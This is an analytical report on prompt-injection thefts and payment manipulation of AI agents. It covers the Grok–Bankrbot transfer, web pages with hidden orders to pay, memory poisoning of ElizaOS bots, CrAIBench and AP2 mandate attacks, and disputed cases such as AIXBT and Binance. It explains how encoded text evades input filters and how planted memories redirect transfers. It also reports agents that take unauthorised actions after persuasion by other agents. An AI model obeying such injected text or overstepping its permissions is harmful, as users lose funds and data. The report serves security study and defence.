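After the theft, Bankr put a stronger block on Grok's account. It also pointed owners to optional controls that let them restrict which internet addresses may use their access keys, give each key narrower permissions, or switch off Bankrbot's responses to replies on X. BeInCrypto presents these controls as new, while CryptoSlate says they were already available. Switching off responses to replies would have prevented this theft, but somebody has to choose that setting, and nobody was looking after Grok's wallet.

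A wallet like that has only the default settings to protect it. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* now lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 per day. No such limit can have applied to Grok's wallet on 4 May, because the transfer was at least 300 times larger. A list of permitted recipients is available too, though it is off by default. (A breach of 14 Bankr wallets two weeks later is a separate case, covered with the other thefts.)

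### Where the fault lay

Both models behaved much as usual. Grok followed a request to translate, decode or reformat text, as people constantly ask it to do, and Bankrbot fulfilled a plain-language request in a post, which is how people pay with it. Bankrbot also identified the sender correctly, since the post came from Grok's account.

The fault was in the rule connecting Grok and Bankrbot, which treated a public post from an account as permission to spend that account's money. The rule is tolerable for human users, who normally write their own posts, but it fails for an account that writes posts at the request of strangers and will repeat their words.

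This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, but the source of the order is harder to trace. The Tymshare compiler received the file name directly from the user who wanted the file. Bankrbot received its order in a post under Grok's name, and nothing in the post showed that someone else had written it. Zealynx concludes that a system should check authority again whenever one agent hands over to another, instead of letting the second agent inherit the first one's authority.

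Bankr's use of the membership token involved the same mistake. Bankr gave a wallet wider powers for holding the token, but anyone who has one can send it to any address without the recipient's approval. Zealynx compares such permissions to "remote configuration changes" because an adversary can trigger them from outside. A harmless version had already happened in March 2025, when someone sent Grok's wallet the 5 million tokens it needed to launch DRB. The membership token can't be the whole explanation, though, because the wallet had paid out 4 ether that month, before Bankr Club opened.

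The prompt injection is clearest at Bankrbot's end, where Bankrbot acted on text that came through Grok's post from someone with no authority over the wallet. It is less clear at Grok's end, because Grok accepts requests from the public and did what a member of the public asked. The order arrived through the owner's channel, as it would have with a stolen password, but the attacker never had the login and had to get Grok to write the order for him.

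The theft resembles the Freysa contest less closely than Zealynx suggests in calling the contest a rehearsal with the same mechanics. Freysa's model paid because a player had misled it about what its payment function did. Bankrbot had no such misunderstanding, and Grok didn't need to believe anything false. The theft would probably have worked just as well if Bankrbot had no language model and simply matched posts against a fixed command format.

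### Should Grok have refused?

Grok arguably bears more responsibility than this suggests. The decoded text was a request to a payment bot to send a large sum to a stranger's address. Grok could have stopped the theft by declining, or by describing the message without tagging Bankrbot. The danger was already known, since a user had taken money from the same wallet in March 2025 and Bankr had publicly announced the block. *How Grok got prompt-injected* (Rivera Campos, 2026) lists the injection through encoded text as a separate failure, alongside the excessive powers of the system around Grok.

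Refusing would have been better, but it is hard to say what rule Grok should have followed. To identify the sentence as dangerous, Grok would have needed information that Bankrbot existed, that it acted on instructions in public posts, that a wallet was attached to Grok's own account and that the wallet now had transfer rights. Another company had created all of these conditions and could change them at any time. Other developers can also build bots that respond to posts on X, and xAI can't train Grok to recognise every phrase that might trigger one. A rule against repeating any instruction would stop Grok from translating many ordinary messages, because they ask somebody to do something.

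Bankr also couldn't have counted on Grok to refuse every time. In August, Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) reported that researchers had used disguised instructions to make Grok hand over users' chats and other personal information. They had told xAI in June, and the attack still worked when the article appeared. This shows that three months after the theft, a disguised instruction could still get past whatever protections Grok had, though the attack stole data rather than money and so doesn't show how Grok would respond to a payment order today.

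Bankr was in a much better position than xAI to prevent the loss. xAI could have made the attack harder, but only Bankr could have ruled it out, because its software ordered the payment. Bankr knew which account the order came from, that an AI wrote that account's posts, how much the order would transfer and whether the wallet had ever paid the recipient before. It could have refused the order without knowing anyone's intentions, and for a while in 2025 it had refused every such order.

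### Why filters miss encoded text

Many systems screen incoming text before the main model reads it. A simple filter looks for words and phrases from earlier attacks. A more elaborate one uses a smaller model trained on examples of attacks. Both depend on the text looking suspicious in a form they can recognise.

A filter that would block a request to send tokens misses the same request in Morse code, because the encoded text no longer resembles one. The main model can still understand it, because it learned many codes, languages and formats from its training data. The attacker needs only one format that the main model can read and the filter can't. This method was already publicly known in 2026. Zealynx notes that OWASP, an organisation that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, already included disguised and multilingual text among its examples of prompt injection.

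The developer could decode everything before screening it, as CryptoSlate suggests, which helps with well-known codes. But attackers can combine codes, explain a new one in the message itself, or split a text into harmless fragments for the model to join. The second request that Gerard describes resembles this last method. A filter able to undo all such disguises would have to be about as capable as the model it protects, and might then be open to manipulation too.

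Screening the model's output is more promising, because Grok's reply had to be in plain language for Bankrbot to act on it. Zealynx says Grok's safety filter checked inputs but not outputs, though it gives no source for this. A filter that withheld anything resembling a command to a payment bot could have stopped this reply.

The decoded message read like a normal Bankrbot request, the kind a customer might post to move his own tokens. It was a theft because the person who wanted the payment didn't own the wallet, and no filter can detect that from the wording. A filter on Bankrbot's side would have had to either block customers' ordinary payments or let this one through.

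### Research on injections relayed between agents

Researchers had described similar attacks before May 2026. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) cites Lee and Tiwari's 2024 work on "prompt infection", in which malicious prompts spread from one agent to the next. It also cites a 2026 study by Lupinacci and colleagues in which an agent that retrieves documents picks up a malicious command and passes it to another agent that has tools. The attack in that study is closer to the Grok theft. In both, one agent reads the attacker's text, and the attack works because another agent, which has the power to act, trusts the first agent's output. Grok passed the order on only once and needed no lasting infection.

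Boots studied a different danger, in which one agent sets out to deceive another. In a typical task, an agent is preparing a briefing for its user and may draft the document but not publish it. A second agent, which has agreed to help, then asks it to publish. In one version of the test the second agent only makes the request, and in the other it also argues that the first agent already agreed to cooperate and should follow through. The history, the request and the user's permissions are the same in both.

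The argument raised the share of cases in which the agents asked to take the unauthorised action from 43.3% to 96.7%. They still judged the evidence in the briefing correctly, so they had not become generally confused, but they treated an agreement to help with one thing as permission for another.

These percentages shouldn't be applied to payment agents. All 1,260 trials used Qwen3-4B, a small model, in two fictional briefing tasks with no money at stake. The model overstepped its permissions in more than four cases out of ten even before anyone argued with it, and a stronger model might resist better. The Grok theft also involved no persuasion of this kind, because Bankrbot was set up to obey.

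In the study, Boots distinguishes three things an agent needs to establish about a request: who sent it, whether the evidence supports what the sender says, and whether the user has permitted the action. Proof of identity establishes only the first, but Bankrbot also accepted it as permission. Boots counts the actions an agent requests separately from those that software carries out, because a permission check can block an action the agent wrongly requested. In May 2026 Bankr had no such check between Grok's post and the transfer.

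## Instructions hidden in web pages, stored memory and payment messages

Outsiders can get text to an agent through a web page, a false record in its memory or a product description. In 2026 security companies found live web pages with instructions for visiting agents to pay, and in tests researchers have used all three routes to make agents pay or choose wrongly. These findings show that somebody has tried the attack and that particular agents can fail, but they don't show that any money was stolen.

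### Live pages that tell agents to pay

In March 2026 Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described twelve live cases of web pages with instructions for AI systems. Four were about money. Text in one page's code told an agent to sign its user up for a paid plan with an AI service. Another page asked for a donation through a link to Stripe, a card processor. A third advertised running shoes for $45, supposedly half price, with hidden text that presented the purchase as an urgent test the agent had to pass. In the fourth case, two sites carried text telling the agent to send $5,000 to a PayPal account.

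Triggering a payment accounted for 6.2% of the attackers' aims in Unit 42's wider data, compared with 28.6% for making a model produce irrelevant output and 14.2% for making it destroy data. These are shares of the injections that Unit 42 detected, so they don't measure how common such pages are on the web. Unit 42 rates the severity of the payment cases as "high", but it bases its ratings on what the attacker wanted because it has little information about which attacks work.

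A month later, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten live pages found by researchers at the security company Forcepoint. Most contained instructions unrelated to payments, such as to reveal a secret key, delete files or write a poem about corn. Of the two that concerned payments, one was the $5,000 PayPal page that Unit 42 had already listed, and the other used an invented metadata label to send agents to a Stripe donation link.

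The PayPal text could be a joke or an experiment. Sewani argues that it must be a weapon meant for immediate use because it specifies the amount, the link and the steps, but this is doubtful. The PayPal account has the same name as one of the two sites, so whoever wrote the text made little effort to hide, and $5,000 is ten times the default limit that Bankr now sets for a single transaction.

Google researchers searched for such pages on a much larger scale, using Common Crawl, a public archive whose monthly snapshots each hold two to three billion pages. They looked for phrases typical of prompt injections, had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, and then checked the results by hand. The last two steps were necessary because most of the phrase matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection.

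The remaining pages mostly contained pranks, advice on how to summarise the page, self-promotion, and attempts to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to delete files. Google judged most of these to be experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and did not list payments as a category. Malicious pages increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not give the number of pages, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

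Google's method would miss some payment scams, because the archive leaves out most social media and any site that requires a login or blocks crawlers, and a search for known phrases can't find an attack written as ordinary sales text. Still, the lack of a payment category in Google's findings is informative, since other reports from the same spring could give the impression that pages with payment scams were everywhere. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covered the Google and Forcepoint findings together because they appeared in the same week, but it was Forcepoint that found the pages asking for money.

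### A three-dollar licence

Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in early July 2026, describes a more carefully designed scam. Someone built a fake documentation page for a Python library and filled it with keywords to make it rank highly in searches. A coding agent looking for help there would read that a certain error meant it lacked a licence, which cost $3.

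The page made this claim in text hidden from human visitors and in the structured data that websites provide for search engines. Some agents may trust this data more than ordinary text. The page accepted card payments through Stripe or a transfer of about 0.0012 ether, and it generated a fake key after an ether payment. Human visitors saw the same payment options, so a developer could fall for the scam too.

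This text presents the payment as a routine step in fixing the user's problem, whereas the PayPal text asks the agent to abandon its task. An agent that is allowed to buy software might reasonably spend $3 on a licence. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, suspects that the scammer chose a small sum to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits, according to SC Media. But the scammer needs a thousand victims to make $3,000.

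Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and ran it on 26 models in a sandbox with no real funds. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This result shows how many models could be fooled, but not how often the attack succeeds against any one of them. The test also started the agent on a path to the page, whereas a real scammer has to wait for an agent that needs this library, trusts the search result and has money to spend.

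A second campaign in the same report imitated DeBank, a website for tracking crypto holdings. Hidden text told models to recommend the fake site as the official one. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also gave them the real site. Without the real site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when comparing it with other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page supplied. This campaign did not ask the agent to make a payment, and any loss would probably have come later, after a person trusted the recommendation.

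The reports overlap, so adding up their cases would count some more than once. Zscaler traced the licence scam to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with ten repositories that led to similar pages. They posed as tools for jobs such as booking restaurants and applying for visas. One linked site was the running-shoe page that Unit 42 had described in March.

| What the page wanted | Sum | Reported by | Known payment by an agent outside a test |
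|---|---|---|---|
| A paid plan with an AI service | None reported | Unit 42 | None |
| A donation through Stripe | None reported | Unit 42 | None |
| Running shoes | $45 | Unit 42; Zscaler lists the site | None |
| A PayPal transfer | $5,000 | Unit 42; Sewani | None |
| A donation through Stripe, on another site | None reported | Sewani | None |
| A software licence | $3, or about 0.0012 ether | Zscaler | None |

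Only the licence scam left a public trail. Its Ethereum wallet had received payments for larger sums, but according to SC Media, none matched the amount on the page. Zscaler thinks the scammer may have used the address before. This is good evidence that no agent had paid in ether by then, but some may have paid by card, which wouldn't appear on a blockchain.

The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), another AI-generated entry, nevertheless says that the two campaigns caused financial losses. Zscaler's report doesn't support this, because the only agent payments it documents took place in Zscaler's own sandbox.

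### How a false memory redirects a payment

A language model doesn't remember earlier sessions by itself. The surrounding software saves notes or conversations and adds some of them to the text the model reads next time. The agent Lobstar Wilde gave away all its tokens after a crash removed part of this record. An attacker can exploit the model's reliance on the record by adding events that never happened.

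In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this on ElizaOS, a popular framework for building crypto agents. Bots built with it managed more than $25 million in total. Each bot kept one history for all its users and channels, so text from a stranger on one platform could affect a customer on another.

The researchers, most of them at Princeton University, first sent a bot a message on the chat service Discord that contained a harmless question and a false record about payments. The bot answered the question and appeared to ignore the rest, but the software stored the whole message. Later, a user on X asked the same bot to make a transfer. The software retrieved the false record as part of the bot's history, and the bot sent the tokens to the attacker's address.

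By then the attacker didn't need to do anything more. The user's request was genuine, so a filter checking it for an attack would have found nothing wrong. The harmful text had arrived earlier, on a different platform, and now looked like part of the bot's own history.

In a second version, the attacker had access to the database where an agent stored its memory and inserted an instruction there to replace the recipient of future transfers. The attacker would have to break in first, as in a theft by stolen access, but he wouldn't take a key or order a payment himself. This still counts as a prompt injection because the planted text changes what the model does with a genuine order.

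Both demonstrations used test networks, where tokens have no value. The researchers moved real money only in a simpler trial, in which they replied to a bot on X and asked it for 0.001 ether. The bot paid them, first on a test network and then on the main Ethereum network. That sum has never been worth more than about $5, and it came from a wallet the researchers had set up themselves.

This simple request stopped working once the researchers marked text from X as untrusted data and told the model not to follow instructions in it. The memory attack still worked against this defence. An ordinary malicious request on X also worked if the bot's owner had recently made a genuine payment through another channel. With a similar transfer in its history, the model treated the new one as normal.

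### The CrAIBench results

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a set of simulated crypto tasks, to measure the problem. The main tests used 135 tasks with several steps each, such as reading a file, checking a price and placing an order. The researchers paired these with 564 attacks that tried to change a recipient, a token or a vote. They gave four models the same core attack texts either in material the agent retrieved while working or as a record in its memory.

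False memories worked more often than attacks in retrieved material on every model, even though the attacks in retrieved material had persuasive wording that named the user and the model, and the false memories had only a neutral introduction. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced model tested, attacks in retrieved material almost never succeeded, while false memories succeeded 55.1% of the time.

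The researchers also tried stronger system prompts. One warned the model about harmful instructions, and another told it to ask the user before any financial transaction. These prompts helped considerably against attacks in retrieved material. They gave some protection against crude false memories, but much less against those written to resemble an earlier decision by the user, since a model has less reason to ask for approval that already appears in its memory.

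Extra training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open model, on thousands of examples, some with false memories and some without. On simple, one-step tasks, the success rate of attacks against the model fell from 85.1% to 1.7%, and the model also completed slightly more ordinary tasks. But the training examples contained the same general kind of attack as the test, so the result is weaker evidence of protection against new kinds of attack.

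All these figures describe models from 2024 and early 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. CrAIBench placed the false record directly in the text that the model read, so its 55.1% success rate applies only once the record is in memory. A real attacker would first have to get the record stored, and the software would then have to retrieve it at the right moment.

*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists product caches and retrieval databases among the places where an attacker can poison the information a shopping agent uses. It also lists the risk that one customer's data will leak into another's, which is essentially what went wrong in ElizaOS. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) describes related work that ties every stored entry to its source so that nobody can later forge its origin.

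Such a record of origin could have shown the ElizaOS bot that a stranger on Discord, rather than the customer, had supplied the payment details. It would help only if the software stopped a stranger's entry from affecting someone else's payment, because a label that the model could ignore would be another model-level defence.

### Buying from other agents

An agent that buys from another agent has to read the seller's messages, because they contain the prices and product descriptions. Microsoft Research tested the consequences in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents ordered from agents that represented businesses such as restaurants.

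Some of the businesses cheated by inventing credentials, claiming false popularity, playing on customers' fears or using prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all these tactics, and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them but was vulnerable to the stronger injections. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, sent all their payments to the dishonest businesses when those businesses used prompt injection.

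The experiment used simulated money and models that are now old. It also found that agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a seller could gain more from answering quickly than from having a better product. A shop that exploits this hasn't deceived the agent, injected an instruction or stolen anything, even if the customer ends up with a worse purchase.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

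Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, on 16 September 2025, according to the AP2 website, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body. The protocol is meant to give shops and payment companies proof that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Version 0.2, released in April 2026, added support for purchases that an agent completes while the user is away.

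The proof consists of mandates, which are digitally signed records of permission. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for that basket.

The merchant signs the final checkout, which lists the items and prices. Software computes a hash of the signed checkout, a short string that changes if anything in the checkout changes. Both mandates contain this hash. A thief who intercepts a payment mandate therefore can't use it for a different checkout, and raising the price after approval causes a mismatch.

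The user can give permission in two ways. In "human present" mode, she sees the finished basket and approves it on a screen that no language model controls. In "human not present" mode, she signs constraints in advance, such as a maximum price or a list of permitted shops. The agent later signs the purchase with its own key, and the merchant and payment companies check it against her constraints.

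A valid set of AP2 mandates shows who approved a purchase and that nobody has altered it since, but not why the agent chose that product or whether what it had read about the product was true. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), by Debi and colleagues, makes this distinction in the first published prompt injection tests of the protocol.

Mandates could even make it harder for a manipulated customer to dispute a purchase. They are meant to serve as evidence under AP2, and a merchant could use them to show that the customer approved exactly what she received. To challenge the purchase, she would need a record of what the agent had read beforehand, which the mandates don't contain.

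AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and tells developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol relies on constraints to limit the damage, so if an agent chooses badly, the payment should still stay within the price and the list of shops that the user allowed.

Constraints can do this only if someone sets them. Louck and colleagues found that Google's sample agent for purchases made with the user present left the list of constraints empty, and that AP2's software treats an empty list as having no violations. The sample agent for purchases made in the user's absence did set a price range and a list of permitted recipients. An empty list of constraints is less serious when the user approves the basket, but they may not know that the agent has rejected a cheaper product because of a false claim.

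### Attacks on AP2

According to Louck and colleagues, Debi and colleagues ran ten trials of one task, buying basketball shoes, on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one attack, product text moved an item up the agent's ranking, and in the other, a malicious user got the agent to reveal another customer's data. The study showed that both attacks were possible in an early version of the protocol, but ten trials are too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

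Aviv and colleagues, most of them at Ben-Gurion University, analysed version 0.2 more systematically in August 2026 and identified 48 threats. They ranked the threats by averaging a conventional severity score with a score for the added risks of AI agents, then multiplying by 0.97 because they were assessing demonstrations rather than attacks seen in real use. Poisoning what an agent reads before anyone signs scored 8.3 and 6.5 out of 10 on the two scales, and 7.2 overall.

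Eight threats scored at least 7, the threshold for "high", in at least one system configuration. These scores estimate how serious an attack would be, not how often it happens. The researchers found no complete public AP2 deployment to examine, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight threats.

The setup determines whom an attacker can reach. If the buyer's and the seller's agents use the same tool server, someone who takes over that server can influence both sides of a purchase. In a marketplace, the user may approve a payment to the marketplace while a seller she can't see supplies the product and the price. The signatures can be valid in both cases.

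The most detailed measurements are from Louck and colleagues (September 2026). They ran Google's sample agents with 51 fictional customers and had a dishonest merchant put text in its product descriptions.

| What the merchant's text changed | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Which customer's saved payment methods the agent looked up | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 90% of 50 attempts |
| The items, prices or recipient in the basket | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56% of 50 attempts |
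| Which product the agent recommended | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 73.3% of 90 attempts |

None of these percentages measures completed thefts. The first attack counted as successful if the agent retrieved a label such as the card type and last four digits, the second if the merchant signed a corrupted basket, and the third if the agent recommended the more expensive product. A person who checked the final basket could still have stopped some purchases.

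The first two rates also come from the last of three rounds, and the researchers improved the wording of the attacks between rounds. The lookup attack succeeded 32% of the time in the first round, 60% in the second and 90% in the third. The basket attack's success rate rose from 14% to 34% to 56%. The model stayed the same throughout, so a single test with fixed wording can greatly underestimate what a patient attacker could achieve.

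### When the text contains no order

In the third attack, the merchant makes a false claim about the products instead of giving the agent an instruction. For example, the merchant might write that the cheaper product has been discontinued and that the more expensive one is its successor. The agent treats the claim as true and chooses the more expensive product.

This is not clearly a prompt injection by the definition used here, because the agent treats the text as information rather than as an instruction. It is closer to ordinary false advertising and could also fool a human shopper. The customer still receives a real product at the advertised price, so she loses only the amount she overpaid.

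Developers can train a model to refuse orders that appear in product descriptions, but an agent couldn't shop if it disregarded every fact in those descriptions. Recent Claude Opus models followed an explicit instruction to promote a product in only 3.3% to 4.4% of cases. The false claim worked in 71.8% of cases across 27 models from six companies. Louck and colleagues used different sets of scenarios for the two tests, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

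In the main product-choice test, Claude Opus 5 fell for the claim only 1.2% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GPT-5.5 and at least 23.3% for each of the 17 Google models. Opus 5 often asked the merchant whether the cheaper product was available, or suggested a third option. An agent can therefore handle such claims sensibly, although a merchant who lies in the listing might also lie when asked.

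The researchers also tried the false claims on Google's consumer assistant. It rejected the strongest one in all eight trials when they pasted it into the chat, but recommended the more expensive product in all twelve trials when it fetched a web page containing the same sentence. The page never had this effect without the sentence. The samples are small, but the difference is too large to be luck.

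The likely explanation is that the assistant's protection covers what users type but not what the assistant retrieves. If so, it does not cover the more important channel, because a dishonest merchant would put the claim on a web page, having no way to type it into the customer's chat. In these trials, the assistant only gave recommendations and did not buy anything.

Signatures can't detect this kind of manipulation. Louck and colleagues checked 68 baskets that resulted from successful false claims, and all of them passed tests for altered prices, hidden items and wrong recipients because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

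AP2's constraints caught cruder attacks when the researchers applied them to recorded results. A list of permitted recipients rejected all 634 attempts to redirect a payment, and a price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated prices. The ceiling missed all 597 cases in which the merchant added an unwanted item without raising the displayed total. It stopped the switch to a more expensive product only if the user had set a tight limit.

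Google accepted the payment-method leak as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer to it. When Louck and colleagues published, they could still reproduce the leak in the current sample code, and Google was still reviewing their reports on false product claims. The sample code uses invented customers, and nobody has shown that a live shop exposed anyone's card this way. But developers often start from sample code, so a weakness there can spread to real products.

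### Confirmed losses

The published record may miss small thefts. A coding agent's owner who sees a $3 charge for a software licence may assume it is genuine, and a shopper may never learn that a cheaper product was still in stock. Card and PayPal records are private, so outside researchers can't search them as they can a blockchain. Larger losses are more likely to become known, but the only large claim is a $40 million theft attributed to memory poisoning, and that cause is disputed.

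There are no confirmed losses from hostile web pages, poisoned memories or manipulated purchases between agents. The Grok theft isn't counted here because it came through a public post on X.

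## Thefts that worked another way, or whose cause is disputed

Lists of prompt injection thefts often include cases that had another cause, or whose cause nobody has established. One of these cases involved about $40 million and another about $6.3 billion, far more than the Grok theft of 4 May 2026, which took roughly $200,000 at most. Counting them as prompt injection thefts therefore greatly overstates the losses from prompt injection.

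### AIXBT: orders from inside the control panel

AIXBT is an AI agent that comments on crypto markets. On 18 March 2025 it sent an attacker 55.5 ether, worth about $106,200. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1003*, the attacker reportedly got into the agent's control dashboard at 2 a.m. UTC and queued two fraudulent prompts telling it to make the transfer. The ether came from a wallet that the agent used to build model portfolios. The agent called it a simulation wallet, but it held real money.

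The agent's maintainer, known as 0rxbt, called the theft a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025) quotes the denial but also suggests that the attacker used a series of social media posts to coax the agent into paying. The article appeared on the day of the theft, before anyone had published a technical account, and it gives no evidence for the posts.

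The confusion probably arises because descriptions of the theft mention "prompts" and "replies", which suggest that a stranger persuaded the agent in a public conversation, as players did with Freysa. But someone with access to the dashboard could put instructions directly into the agent's queue without persuading it of anything. OECD's *AI Crypto Bot AIXBT Hacked* (2025) mentions both the unauthorised access and the malicious prompts, and a reader who remembers only the prompts will classify the case as prompt injection.

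This theft is better classified as stolen access, because the prompts came through the operators' own dashboard. A model trained to ignore instructions from strangers would still have obeyed these prompts, because the agent was supposed to follow instructions sent from there.

This classification relies heavily on the account of 0rxbt, who had a reason to defend the agent. Traders need to hold AIXBT's token to use its market analysis service, and the token's price fell by more than 21% that day. Customers might forgive a stolen login more easily than an agent that could be tricked. However, the repairs are consistent with 0rxbt's explanation. The team paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys, and none of these steps would have made the agent harder to trick. No one has explained how the attacker got into the dashboard.

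### The 14 Bankr wallets

On 19 and 20 May 2026, about two weeks after the Grok theft, someone took money from 14 wallets belonging to Bankr users. Some reports attribute the theft to another prompt injection, others to stolen keys.

The prompt injection explanation comes from a reply by Bankrbot, which the founder of SlowMist, a blockchain security company, then relayed. Relaying it added no evidence, although his name makes the explanation look like an expert's finding.

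Bankrbot's answer is weak evidence because, like Grok's later account of the deleted message, it may have been pieced together from posts about the earlier theft. It would be stronger evidence if Bankrbot's developers had given the model the logs of the 14 transfers, but nothing suggests that they had.

The method used on 4 May also doesn't easily explain the second theft, because it relied on Grok posting what a stranger asked it to, which most people wouldn't do. To rob 14 people by prompt injection, an attacker would have needed another way to give Bankrbot instructions, perhaps through something it read while working for them.

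Stolen keys would explain the transfers more simply, but it isn't clear how someone would have obtained keys to 14 wallets at about the same time. The stolen access could have been either a wallet's private key, which lets a thief sign payments without Bankrbot, or an access key to Bankr's service, which lets a thief give orders as if he were the customer.

No published post-mortem settles the cause. Bankr's logs probably could, since they should show whether each transfer began with a public post, a request made with an access key, or no request to the agent at all. Blockchain records aren't enough to tell, because a valid signature looks the same in all three cases.

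### The $40 million memory-poisoning claim

In January 2026, attackers allegedly used memory poisoning to take more than $40 million from trading agents on the Solana blockchain. If true, this would be by far the largest prompt injection theft and the first known loss from memory poisoning, which researchers have otherwise only demonstrated.

The claim probably refers to the theft from Step Finance, a company that runs a crypto platform on Solana. The blockchain, month and approximate sum all match. But Step Finance gave a different cause. In a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *$40 million worth of crypto stolen from Step Finance* (2026), the company said someone had taken about $40 million from its treasury on 31 January because of "our executive team's devices being compromised". The money was the company's own reserve, whereas the claim is about money held by trading agents.

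The security firm Halborn also describes an attack on private keys and signing systems. It suggests that cold wallets, which keep keys on offline devices, might have prevented the theft. Halborn puts the loss at about $30 million instead of $40 million, but agrees with the company that about $4.7 million was recovered.

Step Finance said that attackers had got into its executives' computers. This explanation is fairly credible because it is more embarrassing to the company than a new kind of attack on AI would have been. The statement doesn't say how the attackers got in, but nothing in it supports the idea that they planted false records in an agent's memory.

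The claim is unlikely to refer to another theft. In early February, Tom's Hardware called the Step Finance theft the largest reported loss from a single platform so far in 2026, and a separate theft of more than $40 million from one platform would have been larger. Losses spread across many agents might not have been counted in that comparison, but their total would not be credible until someone identified the wallets and added up the transfers.

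The sum is also well above the roughly $25 million that all the bots built on ElizaOS managed in 2025. This makes the claim less likely but doesn't disprove it, because other frameworks existed and balances may have grown.

### Binance: an AI tool in the middle of a break-in

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.34 billion from Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange. The previous record crypto theft was $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026). The FBI blamed North Korea, which rejected the accusation.

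In its initial report on 3 November, Binance (2026) listed "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques. Headlines repeated this claim, and it is the only reason to consider the case here. The rest of the attack involved deceived employees, malicious software and stolen credentials.

The attack on Binance began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs its wallets searched for an AI coding tool and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software. The tampered copy had appeared as a search engine advertisement, according to a person familiar with the incident quoted in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned his job and who his colleagues were.

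In September they approached another engineer through a real job-hunting site. A supposed recruiter interviewed him by video and shared a social media account full of personal photographs to gain his trust. He then had a video interview with the supposed chief executive of a company that didn't exist. Near the end of that interview, they told him to download a programming exercise onto his work computer. Binance's security software did not detect the malicious code in the exercise.

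According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, the attackers used this engineer's computer on 20 October to reach an internal AI tool, then used the tool to compromise the computers of two colleagues on the wallet side. One was the engineer from June, and on his computer they found a credential that let its holder run new programs on Binance's servers. On 29 October they logged on to the other colleague's computer, used the stolen credential to start a program of their own, and ran a script that launched the theft.

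The script sent requests to an internal service that signs transactions for Binance's hot wallets, the internet-connected wallets an exchange uses for everyday deposits and withdrawals. The service accepted the requests, so the attackers could start transfers outside the normal withdrawal process without needing a private key. Five wallets sent 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, between 20:05 and 20:09 UTC. Other tokens followed, including 18,270 bitcoin. A day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* said the company had found no evidence of a leaked private key.

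They also used it to give their own smart contract partial control over one wallet. Binance suspended withdrawals, but this permission was recorded on the blockchain, so it kept working. The last unauthorised transfer settled almost four hours after the first, and Binance cancelled the permission 14 minutes later.

#### What Binance has not explained

Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026) points out that the report doesn't explain which function of the AI tool the attackers misused. Several explanations fit the known facts. The attackers may have used the engineer's login to give the tool ordinary commands, which would be stolen access. They may have planted text that the tool later read while working for his two colleagues, which would be an indirect injection. Or they may have exploited a conventional software bug or used the tool to deliver altered code to other computers.

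ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the attackers exploited "a flaw" in the tool. Neither Infosecurity Magazine nor The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) mentions a flaw, so this may be ITPro's own interpretation. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls. That might mean the tool had too much access to employees' computers, but a company would probably do the same after any of these attacks.

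ITPro and The National say the attackers used the tool to take over two engineers' wallets, but other accounts of the report say they took over the engineers' computers. The mistake about the wallets makes the AI tool seem much more directly involved in taking the money than it was.

Ori Segal, who heads Cybore, considers the tool the new element in the attack. According to UA.News' *Expert says Binance's internal AI was used in hack*, he argues that the other steps needed no language model, including the infected installer, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to run programs. He is right about those steps, but the step on 20 October may not have needed a language model either, if the attackers used a tool that could already run commands on other people's computers.

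Even if a prompt injection on 20 October were confirmed, this wouldn't be a prompt injection theft by the definition used here. The transfers happened nine days after the attackers used the tool, and in that time they had to find a credential, log on to another computer and run a script. The script ordered the payments, and nothing published suggests that a model could have made them. An injection would have been one step in the break-in, like the fake interview.

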